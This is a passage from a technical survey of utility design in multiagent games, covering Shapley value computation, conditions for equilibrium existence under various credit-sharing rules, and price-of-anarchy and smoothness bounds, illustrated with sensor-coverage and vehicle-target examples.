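The product is a polynomial in t, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, gives its exact integral from its values at about k/2 well-chosen points. For two vehicles, the single point t = 1/2 is enough, and the product for vehicle 1 there is 0.75. The calculations for different agents can share most of their arithmetic, so the total work for a group grows only with the square of its size.

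*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to explain the predictions of statistical models. The agents are the model's inputs, and the credits measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. On a medical survival problem with 396,065 inputs, the exact version took about five minutes per prediction on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one millionth in each credit reduced this to 0.36 seconds.

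Rounding errors can ruin a method that is exact in theory. Wei and Wei tested one such method on a target attacked by 100 vehicles. It expands the product into its coefficients, which are the subgroup terms added up by subgroup size. These coefficients alternate in sign and reach about 7.6 × 10¹⁵, while the Shapley values are all below 0.02. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so almost no accurate digits were left after the large numbers cancelled, and the error was as large as 0.23. Quadrature avoids these cancellations, and its error was about 10⁻¹⁵.

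### Sampling when there is no shortcut

For other welfare functions, agents can estimate the Shapley value by drawing random orders of arrival, recording what each agent adds, and averaging. If what an agent adds always lies between 0 and 1, Wei and Wei note that

m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

orders are enough to bring every credit within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, 20 agents need about 33,400 orders. Each order takes 20 welfare values, or about 670,000 in total, which is hardly fewer than the million or so needed for the exact answer. With 100 agents, sampling takes about 4 million values, while the exact formula takes about 10³⁰. Sampling therefore pays off mainly for large groups.

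Credits shrink as groups grow, however, so a fixed error matters more. In Wei and Wei's example with 100 vehicles, the true credits lie between 0.0012 and 0.019. Sampling 1,000 orders gave a largest error of 0.0057, several times the smallest credit. With 100,000 orders the largest error was still 0.0008, and the calculation took 40 million arithmetic operations, compared with 29,800 for exact quadrature. The error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many orders.

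Newer methods use each welfare value more efficiently. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) sample random subgroups instead of orders and use each subgroup's welfare to update every agent's estimate, raising it for members and lowering it for non-members. They need a number of welfare values proportional to (n/ε²) × log(1/δ) and memory proportional to n, where n is the number of agents and ε now bounds the square root of the sum of the squared errors. They also show that evaluating each sampled subgroup together with its complement, the agents left out, helps if the product of the two welfare values is positive on average, as it is for a target attacked by several vehicles.

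A bound on relative error may be more useful when credits are small. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) shows how to estimate every Shapley value to within a factor of 1 + ε, with high probability, using polynomially many samples. The paper is about dividing goods, where computing the welfare of even one group requires solving an optimisation problem, so each sample can take a lot of computation.

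Sampling error can also make an agent choose the wrong resource if the error is larger than the difference between its credits at two resources. The estimated credits at a resource add up exactly to the welfare there if all its agents use the same random orders, but only approximately if each agent draws its own. With shared orders the sum is exact because the agents' marginal contributions in each order add up to the welfare.

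### The rules compared

The table is modeled on one in Marden and Wierman's work. The last column gives the number of welfare values needed to compute one agent's credit in a group of k when no shortcut applies.

| Rule | Credits at the target | Budget balanced? | What the agent must know | Welfare values needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.45 and 0.45 | Yes | The group's welfare and the number of users | 1 |
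| Proportional share (weights 0.8 and 0.5) | 0.554 and 0.346 | Yes | The group's welfare and the users' weights | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.4 and 0.1 | Not in general | The group's welfare with and without the agent | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 and 0.3 | Yes | The welfare of every subgroup | 2ᵏ, counting the empty group |
| Weighted Shapley value (weights 2 and 1) | 0.533 and 0.367 | Yes | The welfare of every subgroup and the users' weights | 2ᵏ, counting the empty group |

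## Making sure an equilibrium exists

A distribution rule must guarantee an equilibrium in every game where it might be used. The usual way to prove this is to find a potential function. When each agent chooses a single resource, another way is to add the agents one at a time and check that none of them wants to move afterwards. This method also works for some rules that have no exact potential.

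### Potentials for the standard rules

The joint choice with the highest potential is still an equilibrium if each agent's gain is a fixed positive multiple of the change in potential, and the multiple can differ between agents. Game theorists call this a weighted potential game.

When agents in a game with an exact potential move one at a time and end up where they started, the movers' gains and losses must add up to zero, because the potential is back at its original value. A game where they don't has no exact potential.

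For marginal contribution, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a without i)

The subtracted term is the welfare that the other agents would produce on their own, which i's choice does not affect. When i switches, its utility therefore changes by exactly as much as total welfare does, which makes total welfare the potential. The two terms cancel at any resource i does not use, so i only has to consider the resources it uses. This argument works for any welfare functions. Marden and Wierman note that the designer can instead subtract the welfare that would result if i took some fixed default action, since i's actual choice does not affect that number either.

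The Shapley value reduces to the same argument, because Shapley credits are the marginal contributions to the second function described earlier:

φᵣ(S) = Σ d(T) / |T|, over all non-empty subgroups T of S

If agent i leaves the group, the sum loses the terms for every subgroup that contains i, and those terms add up to i's Shapley credit. The previous derivation therefore works with φᵣ in place of each Wᵣ, and the potential is the sum of φᵣ(Sᵣ) over all resources. For the two vehicles at the target, φ is 1.1, as found earlier.

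Roughgarden and Schrijvers give a proof without subgroup terms. They suppose that the agents at a resource arrive one by one, and they add up the Shapley credit each agent gets in the group present when it arrives. If vehicle 1 arrives first, the sum is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If vehicle 2 arrives first, it is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The sum is the same for every order, so we can assume that an agent about to leave arrived last. Its departure then removes only its current credit from the sum.

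With anonymous welfare functions, equal share passes this test immediately, because the credit on arrival depends only on how many agents are there:

φ(k) = W(1) + W(2)/2 + W(3)/3 + … + W(k)/k

The economist Robert Rosenthal used a sum of this kind for congestion games, in which each driver's delay depends only on the number of cars on the road. For three vehicles that each succeed half the time, φ is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.292 ≈ 1.167.

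Equal share fails the test when the agents differ. At the target, the vehicles' payoffs on arrival sum to 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 if vehicle 1 arrives first and 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 if vehicle 2 does. So if the vehicles leave in the same order they arrived, their gains and losses don't cancel.

The weighted Shapley value produces a weighted potential game. The designer divides each subgroup term by the subgroup's total weight instead of its size. If vehicle 1 has weight 2 and vehicle 2 has weight 1, φ at the target is 0.8/2 + 0.5/1 − 0.4/3 ≈ 0.767. Vehicle 1's departure would lower φ by 0.267, and its credit is its weight times that drop, or 0.533.

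If the designer also sorts the agents into classes that arrive in a fixed order, the agents in the first class receive credit only for terms among themselves. They therefore play a weighted potential game that later classes do not affect. Once their choices settle, the next class plays a weighted potential game with those choices fixed, and so on. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues express this as a potential with one entry per class, where earlier entries take priority over later ones.

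### Games in which equal share leaves no equilibrium

Marden and Wierman's example has two agents and two resources. Resource A produces 6 if agent 1 is there, with or without agent 2, and 4 if agent 2 is there alone. Resource B produces 5 for agent 1 alone, 1 for agent 2 alone and 10 for both. Equal share gives these credits, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
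| Agent 1 at A | 3 and 3 | 6 and 1 |
| Agent 1 at B | 5 and 4 | 5 and 5 |

If both are at A, agent 1 gains 2 by moving to B. Agent 2 then gains 1 by following. Agent 1 gains 1 by going back to A, agent 2 gains 2 by following again, and both are back at A. Every joint choice in the table lies on this loop, so none is an equilibrium.

The problem can also occur when returns diminish, even though the agents at resource B achieve more together than separately. Suppose there are two sectors worth 1 each and two sensors, which detect events with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. In separate sectors they earn 0.8 and 0.1. In the same sector they produce 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and, with an equal split, earn 0.41 each. The weak sensor always gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one always gains by leaving, so there is no equilibrium. The Shapley value gives the weak sensor only 0.06 when the two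 are together, less than the 0.1 it earns alone, so the sensors stay in separate sectors.

### Three conditions for agents that choose one resource

The Shapley value can take a lot of computation, and marginal contribution can distribute more or less than the welfare generated. Marden and Wierman looked for other rules for single-selection games and found three conditions that together guarantee an equilibrium. Each compares two agents, i and j, while the other agents' choices stay fixed.

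- Strength: if i ever earns more than j at a resource they share, then i earns at least as much as j at every resource they might share, whoever else is there. Agent i is then stronger than j. If agent 1 is stronger than agent 2, and agent 2 is stronger than agent 3, then agent 1 must be stronger than agent 3.
- Company: a stronger agent never earns more because a weaker one joins it.
- Proportion: take any resource, and divide what the weaker agent would earn there without the stronger one by what the stronger would earn there without the weaker. This ratio is at least as high as the ratio of their credits at any resource they share.

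The proof constructs an equilibrium by letting the agents choose one at a time, strongest first. Each agent takes the resource that gives it the highest utility given the choices already made. Suppose that none of the agents placed so far would gain by switching, and that the next agent, j, chooses resource r.

An earlier agent at another resource still has no reason to move. The share it would get at any resource other than r, including its own, is unchanged, and by the company condition its share at r would be no larger than before.

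An earlier agent i at r may have lost credit when j arrived, and might now prefer some other resource r′. But j could have gone to r′ and chose r instead, so j would earn no more at r′ than it earns at r. By the proportion condition, moving from r to r′ would multiply i's credit by no more than it would multiply j's:

Uᵢ(r′) / Uᵢ(r) ≤ Uⱼ(r′) / Uⱼ(r) ≤ 1

Here U(r) is what an agent earns when both are at r, and U(r′) is what it would earn by moving to r′ without the other. Agent i therefore stays. The same argument applies to every newcomer, so no agent wants to move once the weakest has chosen.

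An agent will usually have different companions at r and r′, so the proportion condition has to compare each resource with every other resource, not just with itself.

Equal share fails these conditions in the chase between the two sensors. The sensors tie in strength because they always earn the same when together, so either could go first. If the 0.8 sensor goes first, the proportion condition fails because the ratio of the 0.1 sensor's credit to the 0.8 sensor's is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 when they are apart and 1 when they are together. If the 0.1 sensor goes first, the company condition fails because its credit rises from 0.1 to 0.41 when the other sensor joins it.

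The proof assumes that j could have chosen r′. In it, Marden and Wierman let every agent choose from all the resources, as in their sensor problem, where any sensor can watch any sector. If i can reach a resource that j cannot, we can't infer anything about that resource from j's choice of r, and the argument fails.

### Proportional share in coverage problems

Marden and Wierman apply the conditions to sensors that each watch one sector, where a sensor's detection probability doesn't depend on which sector it watches. They use the proportional share rule, with each sensor's detection probability as its weight. Each sensor therefore receives its detection probability multiplied by a rate, which is the welfare in its sector divided by the sum of the detection probabilities of the sensors there.

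The strength condition holds because two sensors in the same sector always earn credits in the ratio of their probabilities. The other two conditions depend on how a newcomer changes the rate. Suppose a sector is worth 1, the probabilities of the sensors already in it add up to s, and the probability that they all miss an event is m. The rate is then (1 − m)/s. A newcomer with probability x adds mx to the welfare, because it makes a difference only when the others miss, and adds x to the sum of the probabilities. The new rate is therefore an average of the old rate and m, weighted more toward m the larger x is.

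The newcomer never raises the rate if m ≤ (1 − m)/s, or equivalently m(1 + s) ≤ 1. This always holds, because m is the product of (1 − p) over the sensors present, and the product of (1 + p) over the same sensors is at least 1 + s. So m(1 + s) is at most the product of (1 − p²), which is at most 1.

A newcomer therefore never raises the rate, as the company condition requires. A stronger newcomer lowers it at least as much as a weaker one, so if each joined the same sector without the other, the weaker would get at least as good a rate, as the proportion condition requires. For example, a sensor of probability 0.5 alone in a sector gets a rate of 1. If a 0.8 sensor joins it, the rate falls to 0.9/1.3 ≈ 0.69, but if another 0.5 sensor joins instead, it falls only to 0.75.

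Marden and Wierman also show that an equilibrium exists if the weights are p/(1 − p) instead of p. A sensor's marginal contribution is its p/(1 − p) multiplied by the probability that every sensor present misses, so this rule scales up all the marginal contributions by the same factor until they add up to the welfare. For the sensors with p = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the marginal contributions of 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.72 and 0.18.

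The rates also provide an argument for the case in which sensors can reach different sectors. Each sensor wants the highest rate it can get, since its own probability multiplies every rate equally. Suppose a sensor leaves a sector where its rate is x for one where its rate will be higher. The sensors it leaves behind still get at least x. The sensors it joins get less than before, but their rate is now the same as the mover's, which is above x. Fewer sensors therefore have a rate of x or below, and those that were below x are unaffected. If all the sensors' rates are listed from lowest to highest, the move has improved the list at the lowest place where it changed.

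Each profitable move improves the sorted list, so no joint choice can come up twice. Because there are finitely many joint choices, profitable moves must end at an equilibrium. Marden and Wierman had left open whether games that meet their conditions are potential games or some variant. Under proportional share in coverage problems, the sorted list guarantees an equilibrium as a potential would, although it does not measure how much anyone gains.

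### Which rules work in every game

Two earlier papers examine which budget-balanced rules guarantee an equilibrium when agents may choose any sets of resources. *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria* (Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant, 2010) shows that, when users share the costs of network links, these rules are the generalised weighted Shapley values. They include splitting a link's cost equally and charging users in a fixed order of priority. *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) proves the parallel result for sharing revenue. It concludes that a local, scalable and budget-balanced rule that guarantees an equilibrium requires agents to compute a Shapley value, although adding a state to the game avoids this limit.

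Both proofs rely on one demanding welfare function, in which a resource produces its full value (or costs its full price) as soon as anyone uses it. Other rules might still work for a different welfare function. The results also did not cover rules that distribute more or less than the total welfare, as marginal contribution does.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues closed both gaps. They took any set of welfare functions and considered all the games a designer could build from it by adding resources and choosing action sets. They proved that a rule guarantees an equilibrium in all these games if and only if it is a generalised weighted Shapley value of some "ground" welfare functions, with the same weights and arrival classes at every resource.

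The ground welfare of a group is the amount the rule actually hands out to it:

W′(S) = Σ f(i, S), over all agents i in S

Under marginal contribution, vehicle 1 gets 0.8 if it is alone at the target, vehicle 2 gets 0.5 if it is alone, and the two together get 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The pair's subgroup term in W′ is therefore 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.8. Splitting this term equally gives vehicle 1 a Shapley credit of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and vehicle 2 a credit of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which are their marginal contributions. Marginal contribution is therefore the Shapley value of W′ rather than of W. If a rule is budget balanced, W′ equals W, and the designer can choose only the weights and the classes.

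An equivalent theorem describes the same rules as generalised weighted marginal contributions. These multiply an agent's marginal contribution by its weight, ignoring any agents in classes that arrive after its own. They use another ground function, W″, in which each subgroup's term is its term in W′ divided by the total weight of the agents who share it. A designer who chooses W′ can directly control how much the rule hands out, while one who chooses W″ gets credits that are quick to compute and a potential that needs no further calculation. When all the weights are equal and there is a single class, the potential is the total of W″ over the resources.

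### The proof by counterexamples

One half of the theorem, that generalised weighted Shapley values always guarantee an equilibrium, was already known. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove the other half by showing how to build, for any rule outside this family, a game that has no equilibrium under that rule.

The proof starts from the fact that agents respond only to their credits, so changing the welfare function from W to W′ doesn't change a game's equilibria if the credits stay the same. Every rule is budget balanced if welfare is defined as the total credit it hands out, so the proof only has to cover budget-balanced rules. It then eliminates rules in stages. Each stage shows that a rule breaking some requirement leaves a particular game without an equilibrium.

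A rule may give credit only to agents who belong to some subgroup that is present and has a non-zero term, and it must ignore everyone else. Equal share breaks this requirement whenever it gives credit to an agent who adds nothing. This can prevent an equilibrium from existing, as the chase between the sensors shows. Even if the weak sensor's detection probability fell to 0, it would still follow the strong one around to take half of its credit.

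The rule must also split each subgroup term separately among the members of that subgroup, with no negative shares. At this stage, each term could still have its own weights.

Finally, the splits must be consistent. The ratio between two agents' shares must be the same in every subgroup that contains both and has a non-zero term. The ratios must also be consistent around any cycle of agents. For example, if agents 1 and 2 split their term equally, and agent 3 gets twice as much as agent 1 from the term they share, then agent 3 must also get twice as much as agent 2. Once all the ratios agree, the proof constructs a single set of weights and classes that produces every split.

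Gopalakrishnan and colleagues follow five rules through these stages for one welfare function with four agents:

| Rule | What the proof finds |
|---|---|
| Equal share | It pays agent 3 half of the welfare at a resource where only agent 4 contributes |
| Agents 1 and 2 split their pair's term equally, but split a trio's term 1 to 2 | The two ratios disagree |
| Agents 1 and 2 split equally, agent 3 gets twice agent 1's share, and agent 2 gets twice agent 3's | The ratios do not fit together around the circle |
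| Agents 1 and 2 split equally, and agent 3 gets twice the share of either | It is a generalised weighted Shapley value with weights of 1, 1 and 2, in which agent 4 always arrives first |
| Marginal contribution | It is the Shapley value of the welfare it hands out |

In covering problems, every subgroup has a non-zero term, so every pair of agents has a term to split, and the splits between pairs determine the whole rule. This made the welfare function especially useful in the two earlier proofs. Welfare functions with fewer non-zero terms give fewer ratios to compare, so proving the theorem for every welfare function took more work.

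All the surviving rules produce potential games, if one counts games whose potential function has an entry for each class. Potential games are a small part of the games that have equilibria, but a designer who asks only for an equilibrium gains no further rules, because the equilibrium must exist in every game that someone could build from the same welfare functions. If a rule's ratios are inconsistent, agents can make a round of moves whose gains do not cancel, even after allowing for the agents' weights. One can then choose action sets that bundle resources so that every move in the round is profitable.

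### Why proportional share is an exception

Proportional share in coverage problems is budget balanced and guarantees an equilibrium in single-selection games, but it is not a generalised weighted Shapley value. With only two sensors, it gives the same credits as the weighted Shapley value with the detection probabilities as weights, because both split the pair's term in the ratio of the probabilities.

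The rules differ once there is a third sensor. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Sensors 1 and 2 split their pair's term in the ratio 1.6 to 1. When all three share a sector worth 1, proportional share gives them 0.422, 0.264 and 0.264. Subtracting the terms for single sensors and pairs leaves the trio's term of 0.2, of which sensor 1 gets 57% and each of the others 21%, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. Since this differs from the pair's ratio, some game must have no equilibrium, by the theorem.

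Such a game needs only four sectors. Sectors A and B are worth 1 each, and C and D are worth 0.6. Sensor 3 always watches A and B. Sensor 1 watches either A and C or B and D, and sensor 2 watches either A and D or B and C. Sensors 1 and 2 therefore always overlap in exactly one sector, and either of them can switch to move the overlap from a sector worth 1 to one worth 0.6, or back.

| Where sensors 1 and 2 overlap | Sensor 1 earns | Sensor 2 earns |
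|---|---|---|
| A or B, where sensor 3 is also present | 0.422 + 0.480 = 0.902 | 0.264 + 0.300 = 0.564 |
| C or D, where they are the only two | 0.554 + 0.332 = 0.886 | 0.375 + 0.208 = 0.583 |

Sensor 1 prefers to overlap at A or B, and sensor 2 prefers C or D. Whatever they choose, one of them wants to switch. Under the weighted Shapley value with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, sensor 1 would earn only 0.877 from an overlap at A or B. Both sensors would then prefer C or D and settle there.

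The sectors do not need to have different values. If we replace A and B with five sectors each, and C and D with three sectors each, all worth 0.2, a single welfare function gives the same credits.

The game has no equilibrium because sensor 2 cannot change one sector without changing the other. If it leaves A, it must also leave D, where it was alone, and join sensor 1 at C. In a single-selection game no such bundles exist, and the argument from the sorted list of rates guarantees an equilibrium. The 2014 theorem and Marden and Wierman's result are consistent because the theorem covers all action sets, while Marden and Wierman's result covers only those with one resource per action. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point to the same problem in networks, where a user's path is a bundle of links and charging users in proportion to fixed weights can leave no equilibrium.

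Even in single-selection games, proportional share guarantees an equilibrium only with the right weights. Equal share is proportional share with equal weights, and under it the sensors of 0.8 and 0.1 keep moving in response to each other and never reach an equilibrium.

### What remains open

Marden and Wierman ended their conference paper by saying that designing rules that guarantee an equilibrium was, in general, an open problem. Their two 2013 papers did not establish whether, for a particular welfare function, better rules existed outside the Shapley family. The 2014 theorem answers this question for agents that may choose sets of resources. The designer can choose the weights, the arrival classes and the ground welfare, but no rule outside the Shapley family can guarantee an equilibrium unless the action sets are known to be restricted.

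It is still unsettled how much agents' choices must be restricted for rules other than weighted Shapley values to guarantee an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues named this as a challenge for later work, since limiting each agent to one resource is much stricter than most problems require. *Stable utility design for distributed resource allocation* (Gopalakrishnan, Nixon and Marden, 2014) also called the characterisation for single-selection games an open problem. It found that other rules work in particular applications, but that only weighted Shapley values work in a broader context.

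If each sensor can watch only one sector, a designer can use proportional share, which needs only one welfare value, whereas the Shapley formula may need thousands. If later sensors can each watch two sectors, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, even if the welfare functions and the sharing rule stay the same.

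## Bounding how good the equilibria are

Once a rule guarantees an equilibrium, the designer needs to know how far welfare in the worst equilibrium could fall below the optimum. When returns diminish, the basic guarantee is that every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare. Adrian Vetta proved this in 2002 for a broad class of games.

### The guarantee of one half

The result needs four conditions:

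- Diminishing returns: total welfare is submodular.
- No crowding losses: total welfare never falls when another agent joins a resource.
- Credit floor: each agent earns at least its marginal contribution to total welfare.
- Credit ceiling: the agents' credits add up to no more than total welfare.

Let a be any equilibrium and b the arrangement with the highest welfare. For each agent i, let Dᵢ be the credit i would earn if it alone switched from its action in a to its action in b, and let Mᵢ be the welfare it would then add to what the others produce. Let W(a + b) be the welfare if every agent could take both of its actions at once.

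*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) presents the proof as a chain of inequalities. Each quantity in the table is at least as large as the one below it, for the reason given. The last two columns give the values at the bad equilibria of the two small games at the start.

| Quantity | Why it is at least as large as the next | Three-site game, marginal contribution | Two-site game, equal share |
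|---|---|---|---|
| W(a) | Credit ceiling | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the credits in a | a is an equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the Dᵢ | Credit floor | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the Mᵢ | Diminishing returns | 1 | 0.4 |
| W(a + b) − W(a) | No crowding losses | 1 | 0.4 |
| W(b) − W(a) | | 1 | 0.4 |

The first and last rows give W(a) ≥ W(b) − W(a), so W(a) is at least half of W(b).

Starting from the equilibrium a, the agents add their actions from b one at a time while keeping their old ones, which raises welfare from W(a) to W(a + b). When agent i adds its action, it meets at least as many other agents at each resource as it would have met by switching alone, so by diminishing returns it adds no more than Mᵢ to welfare.

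In the three-site game every step of the bound is tight, so the equilibrium has exactly half the best welfare. In the two-site game the credit floor is the loosest step, because equal share gives an agent at a crowded site more than that agent contributes.

Games that break one of the conditions can do worse:

- Without diminishing returns, two agents might each have a small job worth 1, while a joint task is worth 100 if both do it and nothing otherwise. Under equal share, neither gains by starting the joint task alone, so they can stay at a welfare of 2.
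- With crowding losses, suppose a site yields 1 for one agent and nothing for two. Agent 1 watches A or B, and agent 2 watches either B and D together or a worthless site. Under marginal contribution, agent 1 at B and agent 2 at the worthless site is an equilibrium with a welfare of 1, but 3 is possible.
- Without the credit floor, suppose nine broken sensors can only watch sector A, which is worth 1. Under equal share, a perfect sensor would earn 0.1 there, so it prefers a sector worth 0.11 that it has to itself. Welfare is 0.11 instead of 1.
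- Without the credit ceiling, a rule could pay every user a site's full value. Ten agents would then all choose a site worth 1 over nine sites worth 0.99, for about a tenth of the best welfare.

When returns diminish, most of the standard rules meet the floor and the ceiling. Marginal contribution meets the floor exactly. It also meets the ceiling, because if agents arrive one at a time, each adds at least what the full group would lose without it, and these additions sum to the full welfare. The Shapley value meets the ceiling exactly, and it meets the floor because an agent adds least when it arrives last. Weighted Shapley values only change how likely each arrival order is, so the same argument applies to them.

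Equal share qualifies when welfare functions are anonymous, since it is then the Shapley value. It can fail when agents are unequal, as in the broken-sensor example. In coverage problems, proportional share also qualifies if the weights are the detection probabilities. A sensor's rate under proportional share is then at least the probability that all the others miss, which is its rate under marginal contribution.

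### Games that reach the bound

The three-site game shows that the 1/2 guarantee for marginal contribution can't be improved, even with only two agents. Equal share needs more agents to get that low. In a covering problem constructed by Marden and Roughgarden, n agents can each choose any of n resources, one worth 1 and the others worth 1/n each.

If all the agents are at the valuable resource, each earns 1/n. An agent that left would also earn 1/n, so this is an equilibrium with a welfare of 1. Spreading out would produce 1 + (n − 1)/n. The ratio is therefore

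n / (2n − 1)

This is 2/3 for two agents, 0.526 for ten and 0.5025 for a hundred. It approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

This equilibrium is not unique. It is also stable for n − 1 agents to use the valuable resource and one to go elsewhere, since the lone agent earns 1/n and would earn the same by joining the others. If the small values are slightly lower, that agent strictly prefers to join. The only equilibrium then has everyone at the valuable resource, with welfare just above n/(2n − 1) of the best possible, so a method of choosing between equilibria could not improve the outcome.

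For covering problems with up to n agents, equal share has a price of anarchy of exactly n/(2n − 1). Paccagnan and colleagues cite a proof that equilibrium welfare cannot fall below this fraction of the optimum, whatever the action sets.

### Sharper bounds from stronger assumptions

A designer who knows more about the problem can often guarantee more than half.

**Extra agents.** Suppose n + k agents play, and the designer compares their equilibrium with the best that n agents could do. If each agent chooses one resource, all resources are open to everyone, welfare functions are anonymous with diminishing returns, and the rule is equal share, then the ratio is at least

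(n + k) / (2n + k − 1)

The proof is short for covering problems. Let W be the welfare at equilibrium. The credits of the n + k agents add up to W, so some agent earns at most W/(n + k). That agent can't gain by moving, so no uncovered site is worth more than W/(n + k). If an optimal arrangement of n agents shares at least one site with the equilibrium, it covers at most n − 1 others, so its welfare is at most W + (n − 1)W/(n + k). If it shares none, its welfare is at most nW/(n + k), which is no more than W. The argument extends to other anonymous welfare functions because an agent who joins a resource adds no more welfare than the equal share it would receive.

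With n = 10, the guarantee rises from 0.526 to 0.690 with ten more agents and to 0.917 with ninety more. Marden and Roughgarden also cover agents with different action sets. If the designer deploys l copies of every agent, the equilibrium has at least l/(l + 1) of the original team's best welfare, which is two thirds when the team doubles. A designer can use such bounds to weigh adding sensors against using a more elaborate method of finding good equilibria.

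**The shape of the welfare function.** Marden and Roughgarden's main bound for agents who can all choose any one resource is

price of anarchy ≥ 1 / (1 + γ), where γ is the largest value of W(k)/W(m) − k/m

The maximum runs over all the welfare functions in use and all k ≤ m ≤ n. It compares m agents using a resource with the k agents that the best arrangement would put there. If welfare grew in proportion to the number of agents, W(k)/W(m) would equal k/m, and γ would be 0. The more sharply returns diminish, the larger the share of the m agents' welfare that k agents could have produced alone.

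The proof replaces the worst-case steps of the general argument with a count of the agents who have to move. Because the agents are interchangeable, the proof can relabel the best arrangement b so that as many as possible stay where they are in the equilibrium a. If a resource has m agents in a and k ≤ m in b, the k agents who stay earn (k/m)W(m) in total, while b produces W(k) there. The difference is at most γW(m). Resources with fewer agents in a than in b add no further loss because returns diminish. Summing over the resources gives W(a) ≥ W(b) − γW(a).

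When k agents at a resource produce √k, γ is 1/4 and the guarantee is 0.8. For example, four agents at one resource produce 2 and earn 0.5 each. If three other resources would each give a lone agent 0.5, no agent gains by moving, even though placing one agent at each resource would produce 2.5.

Letting agents have different action sets weakens the bound. Marden and Roughgarden arrange resources in a row and let agent i choose only resource i or resource i + 1. With suitably scaled square-root functions, one equilibrium has only about 0.77 of the best welfare.

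Marginal contribution does worse than equal share on square-root functions. In the three-site game, suppose k agents produce welfare √k at sites A and B, and C is worth √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 to a lone agent. If agent 1 is at B and agent 2 is at C, welfare is √2, about 0.71 of the best possible welfare of 2. Under marginal contribution, agent 2 would also get √2 − 1 by joining agent 1, so it has no reason to move. Under equal share, it would get √2/2 ≈ 0.71 at B, so it would move. Equal share guarantees about 0.77 of the best welfare for square-root functions, even when action sets differ. Marden and Roughgarden found the same ordering for every power of k between 0 and 1, but left open whether the Shapley value has the better guarantee for all welfare functions.

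**The success probability.** For identical vehicles that each attack one target, γ depends on the probability p that a vehicle succeeds, because the welfare at a target worth 1 is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If every vehicle can reach every target, Marden and Roughgarden's formula gives these guarantees for equal share:

| Success probability | 10 vehicles | 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
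| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The guarantee depends mostly on how many hits a target would receive on average if all the vehicles attacked it. Ten vehicles with p = 0.1 and a hundred with p = 0.01 would both average one hit, and the guarantee is 0.89 in each case. When p is small, the tenth vehicle to attack a target adds nearly as much as the first, so little is lost when many vehicles attack the same target.

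These figures are exact. In the worst game for ten vehicles with p = 0.5, all ten attack a target worth 1, destroy it with probability 0.999 and earn about 0.1 each. The other targets are worth about 0.2 each, so a vehicle that switched to one of them alone would earn the same. The best arrangement sends three vehicles to the first target and seven to separate targets, for a welfare of 1.574.

For any fixed p above 0, the guarantee falls towards 1/2 as the number of vehicles grows. So knowing p doesn't improve the guarantee beyond 1/2 if the designer doesn't know how many vehicles there are.

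### Smoothness

The proof of the 1/2 guarantee uses the fact that a is an equilibrium only once, when it compares each agent's credit with Dᵢ. Every later step holds for any joint choice a. Roughgarden turned this observation into a general method. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of joint choices a and b,

Σ Dᵢ ≥ λW(b) − μW(a)

Dᵢ is again what agent i would earn by switching alone from its action in a to its action in b. If the game also meets the credit ceiling, every equilibrium a satisfies W(a) ≥ λW(b) − μW(a), so its welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the best possible. Vetta's conditions make a game (1, 1)-smooth, so every equilibrium has at least half the best possible welfare.

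The advantage is that the same bound holds when the agents never settle. Suppose chance picks the joint choice each round, with fixed probabilities. These probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent could raise its average credit by committing in advance to one fixed action. Averaging the smoothness inequality over the rounds gives

average W(a) ≥ average Σ Uᵢ(a) ≥ average Σ Dᵢ ≥ λW(b) − μ × average W(a)

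so the average welfare is also at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best.

Agents can reach coarse correlated equilibria by simple learning. In no-regret learning, an agent adjusts its choices so that, over a long run, it earns on average at least about as much as its best fixed action would have earned. If all agents learn this way, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

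In the four-sector game where proportional share leaves no equilibrium, the price of anarchy is undefined, but no-regret sensors would still average at least about half the best welfare. This holds because proportional share with those weights meets the floor and the ceiling, so the game satisfies Vetta's conditions. Roughgarden also shows that smoothness bounds carry over to approximate equilibria. For example, if agents ignore any move that would raise their credit by less than a ninth, a (1, 1)-smooth game still guarantees 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47 of the best welfare.

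*The Limits of Smoothness* identifies exactly which probability distributions over joint choices every smoothness bound covers. This set includes more than the coarse correlated equilibria, so a bound that holds for all of it can be lower than necessary for those equilibria. Nadav and Roughgarden refine the definition of smoothness so that its bounds cover only coarse correlated equilibria and can be better.

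Bounds that use the equilibrium condition more than once, or rely on relabelling agents, may not extend in this way. Marden and Roughgarden's bound for interchangeable agents is an example. With three agents and three identical resources, each producing welfare k^0.9 when k agents choose it, the bound guarantees about 0.963 of the best welfare. But if each agent picks a resource uniformly at random, none can gain by doing anything else, and the average welfare is only 0.959 of the best. Marden and Roughgarden therefore prove separate smoothness bounds for coarse correlated equilibria and for agents with different action sets. For 100 identical vehicles, the more general guarantee is almost equal to the one for interchangeable agents at every success probability.

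### Why smoothness underrates some rules

A smoothness argument first replaces the sum of the credits with total welfare. If a rule distributes much less than the total welfare, this step discards the difference.

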